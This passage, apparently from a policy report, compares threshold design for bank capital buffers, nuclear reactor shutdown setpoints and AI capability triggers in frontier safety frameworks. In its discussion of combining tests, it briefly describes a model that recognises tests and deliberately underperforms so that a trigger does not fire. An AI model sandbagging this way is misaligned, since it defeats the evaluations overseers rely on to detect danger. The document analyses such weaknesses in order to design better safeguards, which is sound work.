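Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that estimates of the trend change as new data arrive, but argue that supervisors need the gap to warn of crises, not to estimate the trend accurately. They compared six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. They scored each one by roughly the chance that it is higher before a crisis than in normal times, so a useless indicator scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The gap, calculated from the data available at the time, was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spent on interest and repayments did better.

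They also tested a gap calculated with later data that supervisors could not have had at the time. It beat the real-time gap only in the last year before a crisis and did much worse at the longer horizons that matter for building a buffer. As in the invented example, this may be because the filter counts more of a boom as normal when later data show that the boom continued.

The two studies judge the same readings by different standards. Edge and Meisenzahl count the second quarter of 2003 as a false alarm because the final gap was not unusually high. But according to the Basel Committee's figures, the real-time US gap averaged 9.3 points in the year to mid-2003 and at least 7.7 in each of the next four years, until the crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. The lowest quarterly reading in those five years was 6.9, so the buffer guide would never have fallen below about 1.5%. The 2003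 reading came early, and a buffer might have slowed the recovery, but the reading hardly looks like a mistake if the purpose was to have capital ready in 2007.

Because the buffer is meant to help banks survive a crisis, the gap is better judged by how well it predicts crises, though that record is still modest. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, studied 41 economies and found that about 30% of signals were wrong, however they calculated the trend. A supervisor who followed the gap mechanically could therefore expect about three years of wrong signals in ten. The best alternative to the Hodrick-Prescott filter reduced that by about three months, and it has its own end-of-series problem. All three authors work at the Bank for International Settlements, where researchers developed the gap, but they report these errors openly.

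The gap also misses crises that start abroad. In the year before the 2007 crisis, it averaged −11 points in Germany and 1.2 in Switzerland. The guide was zero for Germany and never above about 0.3% for Switzerland, although banks in both countries held assets that lost value when the American housing market fell. The Basel rules partly address this by making each bank's buffer a weighted average of the rates in the countries where it lends. A German bank with American loans would therefore have had to hold part of the American buffer.

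### Falling output in 2020

The pandemic exposed a different weakness. The ratio is a confounded measure of credit growth because it also rises when GDP falls. Suppose a country's credit is 150% of its annual GDP, exactly on trend, and output drops by 20% for one quarter. Annual GDP falls by 5% and the ratio rises to about 158%, even if credit doesn't grow. If the trend stays where it was, the gap rises from zero to almost 8 percentage points, and the guide from zero to about 1.8%. A mechanical rule would have required banks to raise capital while output was collapsing.

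Supervisors instead lowered the buffer. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero and cancelled an increase to 2% that it had already announced, and Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who reviewed the rules in 33 countries, describe this as the first time supervisors used the buffer widely in a downturn.

Regulators could ignore the rising gap because the guide was never binding. The 2010 guidance warned against following it when the ratio rose only because GDP had fallen. It is harder to tell from the outcome whether the buffer releases worked. ECB (2021) found that euro-area banks as a whole met the demand for credit, but they had entered the pandemic with fairly strong capital and also benefited from other extraordinary support.

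Economists have proposed less sensitive indicators. Dividing credit by a five-year average of GDP would reduce false alarms in recessions, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis calculate that this ratio would predict crises somewhat less well. Drehmann and Yetman reach a similar result when they replace GDP with population.

### Separate signals for release

Even without a pandemic, the gap is a bad guide to when supervisors should release the buffer. The British gap kept rising after the crisis began and peaked at 23.8 points in the first quarter of 2009, as credit continued to grow and GDP fell. The formula would still have set the buffer at its maximum a year and a half into the crisis, when banks most needed the capital.

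The Basel Committee therefore looked for other indicators of when to release the buffer. Share and property prices began falling too long before past crises. The extra interest that investors demand from risky companies rose sharply in 2008, but it had also done so after the technology boom of the late 1990s, when no banking crisis followed, and it did not signal the American banking problems of 1988. The cost of insuring banks' debts against default tracked the 2008 crisis very well, but the data covered no other crisis.

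The committee set no numerical threshold for releasing the buffer because no indicator was good enough to act on alone. Supervisors are expected to decide by looking at bank losses and signs of market stress. The committee's rules give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase but let a cut take effect immediately. The committee also advises supervisors to announce how long they expect a release to last, because banks are unlikely to use capital they may soon have to replace.

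### Guided discretion and inaction

Before it published the guidance, the committee considered how automatic to make the buffer. *Crisis Aftermath* quotes its view that a strict rule would require confidence that the indicator never sends false signals, which nobody could have. The committee settled on *guided discretion*, under which supervisors must calculate and publish the guide but may set a higher or lower rate if they explain why.

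A supervisor who departs from the guide therefore has to do so in public. But as with the central banks' unemployment thresholds of 2012 and 2013, nothing forces anyone to act. Raising the buffer imposes costs on banks now, while the benefit appears only in a crisis that may be years away, and a supervisor who waits can always cite some indicator that shows no sign of trouble.

When the pandemic began, only five of the 19 euro-area countries had a buffer rate above zero, so most had no buffer to release. Spain's central bank sets its rate every quarter, according to its *Supervision Report 2020*, and had chosen zero each time. The US Federal Reserve had also never raised its rate above zero.

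These zeros are consistent with a bias towards inaction but don't prove one. The guide itself often gave zero, so supervisors who followed it would have chosen the same rate as those who preferred to wait. A large boom raises the trend for many years afterwards, which reduces the measured gap. In Britain, a ratio of 143.6% in early 2007 was 10.3 points above trend and gave the maximum buffer. By mid-2009 the boom had raised the trend to 149.7%, so the same ratio would have been 6.1 points below trend and given no buffer. A country could therefore return to its pre-crisis level of debt without the guide calling for a buffer.

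Discretion also allowed the Bank of England to raise its buffer rate while the British gap was well below zero. It had capital to release in March 2020 only because of that increase. An automatic link to the gap would have stopped regulators from raising the buffer too late in a boom that the gap detected, but it would also have prevented the Bank's increase.

### A buffer in normal times

Some supervisors have since made the buffer less dependent on early detection. Under a *positive neutral rate*, banks hold some of the buffer even when risks are neither high nor low. The Bank of England adopted this approach in 2016 with a neutral rate of 1%, and raised the rate to 2% in 2019. After the pandemic, Sweden and the Netherlands also chose 2%, and Spain introduced a rate of 0.5% in October 2025 as a step towards 1%. The Basel Committee supported the approach in 2022 but left it optional.

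If the default buffer is above zero, banks have capital that can be released even when supervisors hesitate or the credit-to-GDP gap fails to signal a boom. The capital is also available in shocks such as a pandemic, which no measure of credit could have predicted.

The drawback is that banks hold the extra capital in many years when it turns out to be unnecessary. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite median estimates that each additional percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1% to 0.2%, which implies that a neutral rate of 2% might initially lower GDP by 0.2% to 0.4%. They also cite estimates that better-capitalised banks benefit the economy in the long run. Edge and Meisenzahl cite an estimate that even a 10-point increase in capital would raise loan rates by at most 0.35 percentage points, which implies at most about 0.07 points for a 2% buffer.

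A neutral rate also does not help supervisors decide when to release the buffer. They still have to recognise a crisis from incomplete data, and if they hesitate, the capital remains unavailable when banks need it.

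## Reactor shutdown settings that allow for instrument drift

A nuclear reactor's protection system acts automatically, whereas a banking supervisor must decide in a crisis whether to act. Engineers can rely on an automatic rule because they allow for instrument drift. They estimate how far the readings will drift, set the shutdown value that far short of the dangerous one, and regularly check the instruments against a known reference.

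### From the safety limit to the setting

Sensors in a reactor measure quantities such as power, temperature and pressure. A sensor and the electronics that process its signal form a *channel*. The channel *trips* when its signal crosses a set value called the *setpoint*. If enough channels trip, the shutdown system inserts control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

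In the 1970s many American setpoints left too little room for error. According to *Issue 3*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), plants filed an average of 258 reports a year between 1976 and 1978 about setpoints that had drifted past their permitted limits, a tenth of all their incident reports. The International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineering association, began work on a standard in response. The preface to the current version, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), gives too small a margin as the most common cause. Some plants had put the setpoint exactly on the limit. Other setpoints had a defect similar to that of a saturated AI test. They were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them out of range, and the channel could no longer trip (ISA, 2000).

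The NRC's current guidance, Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), accepts the ISA standard as a way of meeting the law. A 2014 draft with the same title explains the method in more detail. The NRC never adopted that draft, but the basic method is the same in both.

Engineers choose a reactor's shutdown setting by working backwards from the *safety limit*, a bound on an important quantity, such as coolant pressure, that protects the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. The *analytical limit* is the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes that the shutdown begins. Engineers find it by calculating how an accident would unfold and allowing for the time the equipment needs to act, so that the shutdown takes effect before the reactor reaches the safety limit.

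The *allowable value* is the highest trip value that a technician may find in a test and still trust the channel. It is below the analytical limit by the size of the errors that are absent during a test, such as those an earthquake or the heat of an accident would cause. Technicians adjust the channel to the *nominal trip setpoint*, which must be below the analytical limit by at least the total error, including drift until the next test. For quantities that are dangerous when too low, such as coolant flow, both values are above the limit instead.

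### Calculating the margin

Some instrument errors are random, and others are biases that always push the reading in the same direction. If the random errors *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are independent, the margin is

margin = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + *e*₃²) + bias.

In a hypothetical example, a channel measures reactor power, and the analytical limit is 110% of full power. The random errors are 1.0 percentage points for the instrument's accuracy, 1.5 for drift until the next calibration and 1.0 for the effects of heat during an accident. The heat also biases the reading 0.5 points low. The random errors combine to √(1.0² + 1.5² + 1.0²), or about 2.1 points. Adding the bias gives a margin of about 2.6 points, so the nominal setpoint is about 107.4%.

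The allowable value only has to account for the two effects of heat, because the technician's measurement already includes any drift. It is therefore 110 − 1.0 − 0.5, or 108.5%.

Adding all four errors directly would give a margin of 4.0 and a setpoint of 106%, closer to normal full power, which would cause more unnecessary shutdowns. Independent random errors seldom all reach their worst values in the same direction at once, so the square-root formula gives a smaller total. The formula is valid only if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or one that a normal distribution safely covers.

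The margin depends on accurate error estimates. The ISA standard requires each random error figure to cover at least 95% of cases with 95% confidence. A small sample can make an instrument look steadier than it is, so engineers have to widen their estimate when they have few measurements. For normally distributed errors, a very large sample justifies a range of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average, while ten measurements require about 3.4. Where engineers can't collect enough measurements, as with rare conditions such as earthquakes, they use a worst-case bound and document the reasons for it. Since random errors fall in both directions, a channel with the minimum margin has at most a 2.5% chance of tripping beyond the analytical limit because of measurement error.

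A large margin can cause so many needless shutdowns that operators are tempted to reduce the margin. The 2014 draft strongly discourages this and suggests better instruments or more frequent calibration instead.

Engineers and the NRC have also debated how drift accumulates. Suppose a manufacturer states a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range every six months, and the plant calibrates every 24 months. If the changes in each six-month period are independent, they combine to √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5%. If the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction, the four changes add up to 1%. The draft called for the larger figure. The NRC has also generally accepted statistical estimates, which a plant can base on its own calibration records.

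### Calibration and the as-found check

At each calibration, a technician feeds the channel a known signal, using separately calibrated test equipment. The value at which the channel trips is the *as-found* value. The technician then adjusts the channel to within a small tolerance of the nominal setpoint and records the new trip value as the *as-left* value. The difference between the as-found value and the previous calibration's as-left value shows how far the channel has moved between calibrations.

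Engineers calculate in advance how large that movement should be. The NRC draft recommends an *as-found tolerance* that includes 95% of the changes expected in a healthy channel, so about 5% of tests on healthy channels will raise a false alarm. When setting this tolerance, the smaller estimate of error is the more cautious one. Overestimating errors makes the setpoint safer but widens the tolerance, which can hide a fault.

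In the example, accuracy and drift together give a tolerance of √(1.0² + 1.5²), or 1.8 points. If a technician left the channel at 107.4% and now finds it at 105%, it has moved 2.4 points in the safe direction. The plant still has to investigate, because the channel moved more than the engineers predicted. If the technician finds it at 108.8%, it has moved only 1.4 points, but it still fails because it is above the allowable value of 108.5%.

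This second check used to be the main one. The NRC now judges a channel mainly by the as-found tolerance, because many older plants had set their allowable values without a consistent analysis of the errors.

When an instrument channel drifts too far, staff must establish whether it works properly before they return it to service. If it doesn't, they repair it or take other action required by the plant's licence, which can include shutting down the reactor. They may accept excess drift if it is infrequent and not improbably large. Under the draft, they should also re-examine the original error estimates, since a working instrument may drift more than expected.

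The NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989) says that repeated drift in the same direction deserves its own review. It also describes how Dresden Unit 3, a plant in Illinois, replaced mechanical instruments with electronic ones in 1985. The existing margin had been calculated for the mechanical instruments. The electronic ones drifted more and responded more slowly, but inspectors found that nobody had evaluated how this affected the reactor.

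### Two votes out of four

Calibration cannot prevent a channel from failing between tests. Many reactors therefore have four channels for the same quantity and shut down when any two of them trip. If each channel wrongly trips with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a false shutdown is

6*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

The three terms are the chances that exactly two, three or four channels trip. The system fails to shut down in an emergency only if at least three channels fail, which has the probability 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴ if each channel fails with probability *q*. With both *p* and *q* at 1%, the results depend on how many votes the system requires:

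| Channels that must trip | False shutdown | Failure to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| Three of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| Four of four | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

Requiring two votes out of four makes both kinds of error much rarer than in a single channel, which moving that channel's threshold cannot do. Designers choose two votes over three because a failure to shut down is worse than a false shutdown. The arrangement also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing. During the test, two of the remaining three must trip, and the chance of a failure to shut down rises about 75-fold but is still only about 0.03%.

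All these figures assume that the channels fail independently, but a *common-cause failure* disables several at once. If 5% of a channel's failures have a cause that affects all four, the chance that all four fail together is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, which is more than a hundred times the 0.0004% in the table.

As the NRC review of the 1970s reports noted, the redundant instruments may well drift together because they are identical, measure the same quantity and work under the same conditions. If all four power channels read 3 points too low, voting among them won't correct the error, just as averaging many readings doesn't remove an error they share.

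The NRC traces concern about common-cause failures in reactor protection to early 1969, and later experience confirmed the problem. In one case, the springs meant to open a set of electrical breakers had become too weak, and because every breaker used the same mechanism, none would have opened when the voltage dropped. In some boiling-water reactors, water could collect in part of the shutdown system and obstruct the control rods, even if the sensors worked well. Digital systems add the risk of a software defect present in every channel. According to NRC guidance, such a defect can also start a safety system when it is not needed.

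The main protection is to measure different quantities with different kinds of instruments. A dangerous rise in power usually also raises temperature or pressure, and a fault in the power detectors is unlikely to affect the pressure sensors. This was one reason the NRC considered setpoint drift a very small danger, despite hundreds of reports a year. It also noted that regular tests limit the drift and that most of the measured quantities change quickly in a serious accident. If power were rising by 10 points a second, an error of 2.6 points would delay the trip by about a quarter of a second.

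### What AI capability tests lack

Reactor power is a physical quantity with one true value, while a model's measured capability depends on elicitation and scoring. The 2014 draft calls for a setpoint method explicit enough that analysts working independently reach the same answer. A single evaluator, METR, obtained three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was at least 24 times the lowest.

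A difference between scoring rules is systematic, so an engineer who did not know which rule was right would have to allow for all of it. With a limit of two working months, or 333 hours, a 24-fold allowance puts the trigger at about 14 hours, not far above METR's lowest value for a model that already existed in June 2026. The reactor in the example can run at full power because its margin takes up only 2.6 of the 10 points between normal operation and the analytical limit. In AI, the margin could take up nearly all of the gap between today's models and dangerous ones.

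AI developers also have no equivalent of the technician's known signal. No model is known to be just capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so developers can't use one to check whether a test detects the danger. A developer could, however, keep an old model unchanged and rerun it each time the test is used. A different score would reveal more lenient grading or a faulty test setup, such as the bug in Anthropic's research tests. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, although it would be of little use for an index like Anthropic's AECI, where refitting with each release changes the old models' scores. A steady score would show that the test still gives the same readings, but a given score might no longer correspond to the same danger.

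Error estimates are also weaker for AI tests than for nuclear instruments. Nuclear plants can compare many calibrations of the same type of instrument over decades, while AI developers usually test a model a few times before replacing it with another that may respond to the test differently. Even ten repetitions of a test would require a margin of 3.4 standard deviations, and trials with human participants are too slow and expensive to repeat that often. Developers would mostly have to use worst-case bounds, as engineers do for earthquakes, and these would have to be wide because there is so little data.

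A developer could combine several AI tests by vote, as reactors combine their channels, but many of the tests share causes of failure. A model's scores can fall on every biology test at once if testers elicit its abilities poorly, or if it recognises the tests and holds back. Tests of different kinds are more independent, but they may disagree for good reasons, as the virology questions and the laboratory trial with novices did in 2025. The result of a vote between them would have depended on how many tests of each kind the developer had included.

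The most serious gap in applying this method to AI is the lack of an analytical limit to start from. Reactor engineers know enough about how fuel and pressure vessels fail to derive one, and can then subtract a margin from it. Nobody can yet calculate the test score, pace of AI research or amount of training compute at which a catastrophe becomes possible, even though developers can count compute fairly accurately. A company that knew its measurement error exactly would therefore still not know where to put the threshold.

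## Design choices compared across the cases

The designers in all seven cases had to cope with an unstable indicator, but only the reactor engineers could calculate where to set their threshold. The others based theirs on past data or expert scores, or chose a round number.

| Indicator | Target condition | Main instability | Direction of error | What the design did about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
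| Rise in unemployment (Sahm rule) | A recession has begun | Confounding by new job seekers | False alarm in 2024 | Averaged three months and measured the change, not the level |
| Training compute | A model has high-impact capabilities | Drift as algorithms improve | Misses efficient models, flags outdated ones | Let the European Commission move the line, designate models below it and hear objections |
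| Biological and cyber test scores | A model gives serious help with an attack | Saturation, and noise in small trials | Often unknown, with precaution favouring false alarms | Added safeguards once tests could not rule the danger out |
| Slope of Anthropic's AECI | AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Confounding and re-estimation | Possible false alarm, and late if real | Left the attribution to the company's judgement |
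| Pace of model generations (OpenAI), or METR's time horizon | AI research is automated | Undefined unit, or disputed scoring | Late for the pace, either way for the horizon | Required the pace to last for months |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | Risk is building up across the banks | Re-estimation of the trend | Early or false alarms, and misses of crises from abroad | Raised the buffer gradually and let supervisors depart from the guide |
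| Reactor instrument signal | The reactor is nearing its safety limit | Drift | Either way | Added a margin, regular calibration and voting among channels |

### An earlier line

A threshold set below the dangerous level allows for noise and for any drift whose size the designers can estimate. Reactor setpoints are the best example. In AI, an earlier line also has to buy time to build the safeguards, and this can take up more room than the measurement error. If capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take *L* months to build, the line can be no higher than

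line = dangerous level / 2^(*L*/4).

A developer that needs a year to prepare safeguards must therefore start when capability reaches one eighth of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 333 working hours, the two months in the proposed METR trigger, the threshold should be about 42 hours. If the safeguards take six months, it could be 118 hours. Neither figure allows for measurement error.

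*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins partly because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But a margin offers little protection against a large jump in capability, because a new model can pass both the threshold and the dangerous level between two tests. Claude Mythos Preview showed that a single model can land well above the trend.

A threshold that triggers earlier produces more false alarms. Google DeepMind kept the burden of a false alarm low by responding to its 2025 cyber alert with more tests and faster work on safeguards.

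### Waiting for a second reading

Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold reduces false alarms from noise. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, and each test has an independent 10% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 34%. If two consecutive readings must exceed the threshold, each pair has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, and the chance over the year falls to about 3%.

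If both readings use the same biased benchmarks, the second will repeat the first one's error, and the false-alarm rate for the pair stays near 10%. Even if the shared bias causes only half of the false alarms, the rate is still about 5%.

When the danger is real, requiring a second positive reading delays the response by at least one testing interval. The harm from that delay depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.2-fold during a one-month wait, 1.7-fold during a three-month wait and 2.8-fold during a six-month wait. The delay is often longer than one interval, because a single negative result restarts the count. A test that detects a real danger 90% of the time needs 1.1 readings on average to produce one positive result, but 2.3 to produce two in a row.

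The Sahm rule can use a three-month average because new figures arrive every month and a recession rarely doubles in severity during the wait. OpenAI's requirement that a fivefold acceleration last "for several months" is harder to defend, since each month of waiting allows five months of progress at the normal rate. A developer that wants confirmation would do better to repeat the test immediately with different tasks and graders. This makes the errors more independent than running the same test again later would, and it takes days or weeks instead of months.

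### Separate levels for switching on and off

A thermostat that turned the heating on and off at exactly 20 degrees would switch constantly, so most turn it on slightly below that temperature and off slightly above. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*. It prevents noise and small revisions to an estimate from reversing a recent decision.

Suppose a company retests a model every month, the readings have a standard error of 5 points, and the true value is exactly 100. With a single threshold at 100, the safeguard would switch on or off in about half of all months. If it switches on at 100 but off only below 90, only a reading more than two standard errors too low switches it off, which happens 2.3% of the time. The safeguard then changes state about once every 23 months. But false alarms last longer. If the true value is a harmless 95, only 16% of readings fall below 90, and the safeguard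 stays on for about six months on average.

AI developers have had little need for hysteresis because they rarely remove a safeguard once they have added it. Hysteresis would matter for a measure as expensive as a pause. Anthropic's slope ratio could fall back below 2 just because the company refitted its index, and it would make no sense to end a pause for that reason.

The evidence used to lift a safety measure can also differ from the evidence that triggers it. Bank supervisors use the credit gap to help decide when to build up the buffer, but they release it when they see losses and market stress. The perplexity limits OpenAI has proposed are similar, in that developers would stop based on capability and continue based on safeguards. Pachocki wants developers to agree on the necessary monitoring improvements before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits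 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This order is important because a company that has already stopped has a strong incentive to judge its monitoring good enough.

### Joining indicators with "and" or "or"

A second indicator can filter out errors that affect only the first. How much it helps, and with which kind of error, depends on how the designer combines them. If each test has a 10% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, and their errors are independent, the results are:

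| The trigger fires when | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One test is positive (single test) | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two tests are positive ("and") | 1% | 19% |
| At least one of two is positive ("or") | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three are positive | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Michaillat and Saez's recession rule requires a signal from both unemployment and vacancies, but this did not help in 2024 because the end of the pandemic affected both.

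Employ America compared unemployment, job openings and the employment of people of prime working age, and found that none gave the earliest signal in every recession. Prime-age employment did badly in the early recessions but gave advance warning in 2001 and 2008. Adding it to a trigger as a further requirement would have delayed the signal in the older recessions, while adding it as an alternative way to meet the trigger would have brought the signal forward in the recent ones, at the risk of more false alarms.

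Both rules can fail when one of the tests has stopped working. A saturated AI test is positive for every strong model, so an "or" rule that includes it fires for all of them, while an "and" rule depends entirely on the remaining tests. A model that deliberately fails one test can keep an "and" rule from firing. In 2025, when the virology questions and the laboratory trial with novices disagreed, an "or" rule would have fired and an "and" rule would not have.

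### Freezing the test and the baseline

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose past three hours. A trigger set at three hours would have fired months after GPT-5's release, even though the model had not changed. A rule can prevent this by specifying which version of the test applies until a stated date.

A frozen test becomes less informative over time because models approach the maximum score, its questions leak into training data, and developers learn what to prepare for. The rule therefore needs to state in advance when a new version of the test replaces the old one, for example once the best model scores above 90%. Both versions should run side by side for at least one generation of models.

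The overlap shows how far the scores differ, but whether to move the threshold depends on why the designers chose it. If they chose three hours because a task of that length is dangerous in itself, and the new version measures length more accurately, the threshold should stay at three hours. If they chose it because a model with that score worried them, they should move the threshold to that model's new score. If they never recorded their reasons, they will have to argue about whether to move it after everyone knows which choice favors the company.

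Freezing also matters for the baseline a developer compares its model with. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company can measure risk against a fixed date, such as 2023, or count only what its model adds to the tools already available. The second approach adapts to a changing world but permits "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If each of ten successive models adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 63%, although no single step looks alarming. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a developer that keeps to it may fall behind competitors that don't.

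### A fixed protocol for scoring and elicitation

The same test version can still give very different results if the scaffold changes, as with Claude Opus 4.6, or if cheating is treated differently, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixing the scaffold, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating in advance removes this variation and prevents anyone from choosing the protocol after seeing the results.

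A fixed protocol makes the test less realistic, because attackers and a company's own researchers will not keep to it. It suits comparisons between models, but a safety decision should reflect the best performance anyone can get. A rule could combine the fixed protocol with tests that use other scaffolds, letting an unusually high score from a better scaffold set off the trigger but never letting a low score from a worse one cancel it. This would cause more false alarms, since the highest score from many attempts is partly luck. Repeating the best setup on new tasks would remove most of that luck.

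### Scheduled recalibration

The relation between the indicator and the danger changes, and no protocol can prevent that. Reactor technicians correct drift by testing each instrument on a schedule, and compute thresholds need scheduled checks too. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the capability produced by a given amount of compute doubles in about seven and a half months. If they become six times as efficient, it doubles in less than five. The European experts' suggestion of a review twice a year is therefore about right if errors of that size are acceptable.

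AI has no known reference signal, so recalibration is partly negotiation, and companies can ask for a looser threshold at every review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed twelve companies, found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a threshold was loosened to correct an error or to weaken a commitment.

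Anthropic publishes such a log. In the April 2026 entry, it explains that readers had pointed out unclear language, and it describes the new definition of the AI research threshold as a minor update that does not significantly change the policy's substance. Readers can dispute that description, given what the choice meant for Claude Mythos Preview, but only because the old wording, the new wording and the date are all public. A stricter rule would apply any loosening only to models whose tests had not begun.

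### Graded measures

Small measurement errors do little harm when crossing a threshold by a small amount has only a small consequence. The bank buffer works this way between its lower and upper thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe a coarser version from other industries, with two thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This middle category avoids treating a hundredfold range of risk as either safe or forbidden, though critics call it vague.

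For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest intermediate consequences such as notifying the board or a regulator, or running further detailed tests, possibly with outsiders. Delays can also vary in length. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, according to the Greek news report InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company can commit to a six-week delay on weaker evidence than it would need for a pause without an end date, because the commitment is much smaller.

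Graded measures don't help with large measurement errors. They can also make it easy for a company to stop early, because once it has notified its board and run more tests, it can claim to have responded without taking the expensive measures.

### Safeguards by default

When a test can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, a developer can apply the safeguard until someone rules the danger out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra, and some bank supervisors now require banks to hold part of their capital buffer even in normal times. This is the only design choice here that still protects people when the indicator fails completely. The drawback is that a safeguard may stay in place for years unnecessarily, so the method best suits measures that impose little burden.

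In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a law that could include a default wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The wait would not depend on measuring how much AI speeds up research, which Anthropic has struggled to estimate. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom.

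The length determines what evaluators can do in the meantime. Fourteen days gives them ten working days, which is how long METR had for its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Sixty days would be just enough to run another eight-week laboratory trial with novices, but probably not to analyse it. If other developers did not wait, a frontier that doubles every four months would advance by about 8% in 14 days and 40% to 70% in the longer period.

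The proposal still needs some kind of threshold to define a powerful model. But a harmless model wrongly classified as powerful would lose two or three months of use in research, far less than it would lose under an indefinite halt.

### An independent measurer

In the economic cases, the banks and households affected by the trigger do not produce the indicator. Reactor operators test their own instruments, but they follow methods the NRC has reviewed, and NRC inspectors can examine the records. AI companies usually choose the test, run it, interpret the result and face the consequences if it is positive.

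Few companies have internal checks that might compensate. Seven of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would conduct mandatory tests, and evaluators would have about the same access as employees.

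Using an outside evaluator reduces gaming but not noise, drift or saturation. An outside evaluator is not fully independent if it relies on the company for access or hopes to be hired again, since it then has a reason to be accommodating. Evaluators also need time, and a tight release schedule can limit them as much as a refusal of access.

### Whether the number should bind

Supporters of a binding numerical threshold distrust judgement under commercial pressure. By the time a test result arrives, a company may have spent heavily on the model and announced its release, and its staff can find reasons to dismiss the result. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing "(or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A fixed number also lets outsiders check whether the company kept its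 word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause, and that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had honoured these commitments.

California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, but when a framework is vague, it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical threshold would make violations much easier to identify, so companies have a reason to leave numbers out unless the law requires them.

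Opponents reply that a bad number forces a company into the wrong action. Automatic rules would have sent out stimulus payments in 2024 while the economy was growing, raised interest rates in 2014 when wages were weak, and made banks find more capital during the pandemic. Employ America objects to treating one side of a threshold as safe and the other as dangerous, since some risk remains below it. A binding number also gives companies a reason to influence the measurement. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit uncertain and subjective estimates to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

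Anthropic now mostly takes this second view. It says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. OpenAI likewise expects any shared standard to require some judgement.

Binding numbers and expert judgement can both fail, and which failure is worse depends on whether the measurement or the decision-maker is less reliable. Training compute can be measured to within about 30%, and few would trust a company's unsupported opinion of its own model that far, so a binding number makes sense for the duty to notify a regulator. When a time horizon varies 24-fold between scoring rules, even a biased expert who looks at all the evidence may be more reliable than the number. But judgement can be gamed too.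 Anthropic was probably right to judge Mythos Preview by the intended meaning of its novel-weapons threshold, but a less careful company could use the same method to excuse a dangerous model.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want neither option. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for people to control, Common Dreams reports. A ban would settle what the safety measure should be, but the measurement problem would remain because someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful, preferably before a developer finishes building one.

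### A review with a deadline and a default

A compromise between the two positions is a rule under which crossing the threshold triggers a public review instead of the safety measure. The review needs a deadline and a default that applies if nobody decides in time, because otherwise it might not lead to any action.

Suppose the deadline is 60 days. When a measurement crosses the threshold, the company publishes it with the test version and protocol, and interim safeguards take effect, such as restricted access and a ban on using the model to develop successors. An outside reviewer can order a second test with different tasks, and publishes a decision with reasons by day 60. If the reviewer has not decided by then, the full safety measure applies until they do.

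The default, meaning what applies until someone makes a decision, determines who gains from delay. The central banks' 2014 reviews had no default, and a bank buffer of zero stays at zero if supervisors do nothing. The EU AI Act comes closest to the proposed rule, because a company's duties continue while the Commission considers its objection. Under a strict default, a company that withholds evidence only prolongs its own restrictions.

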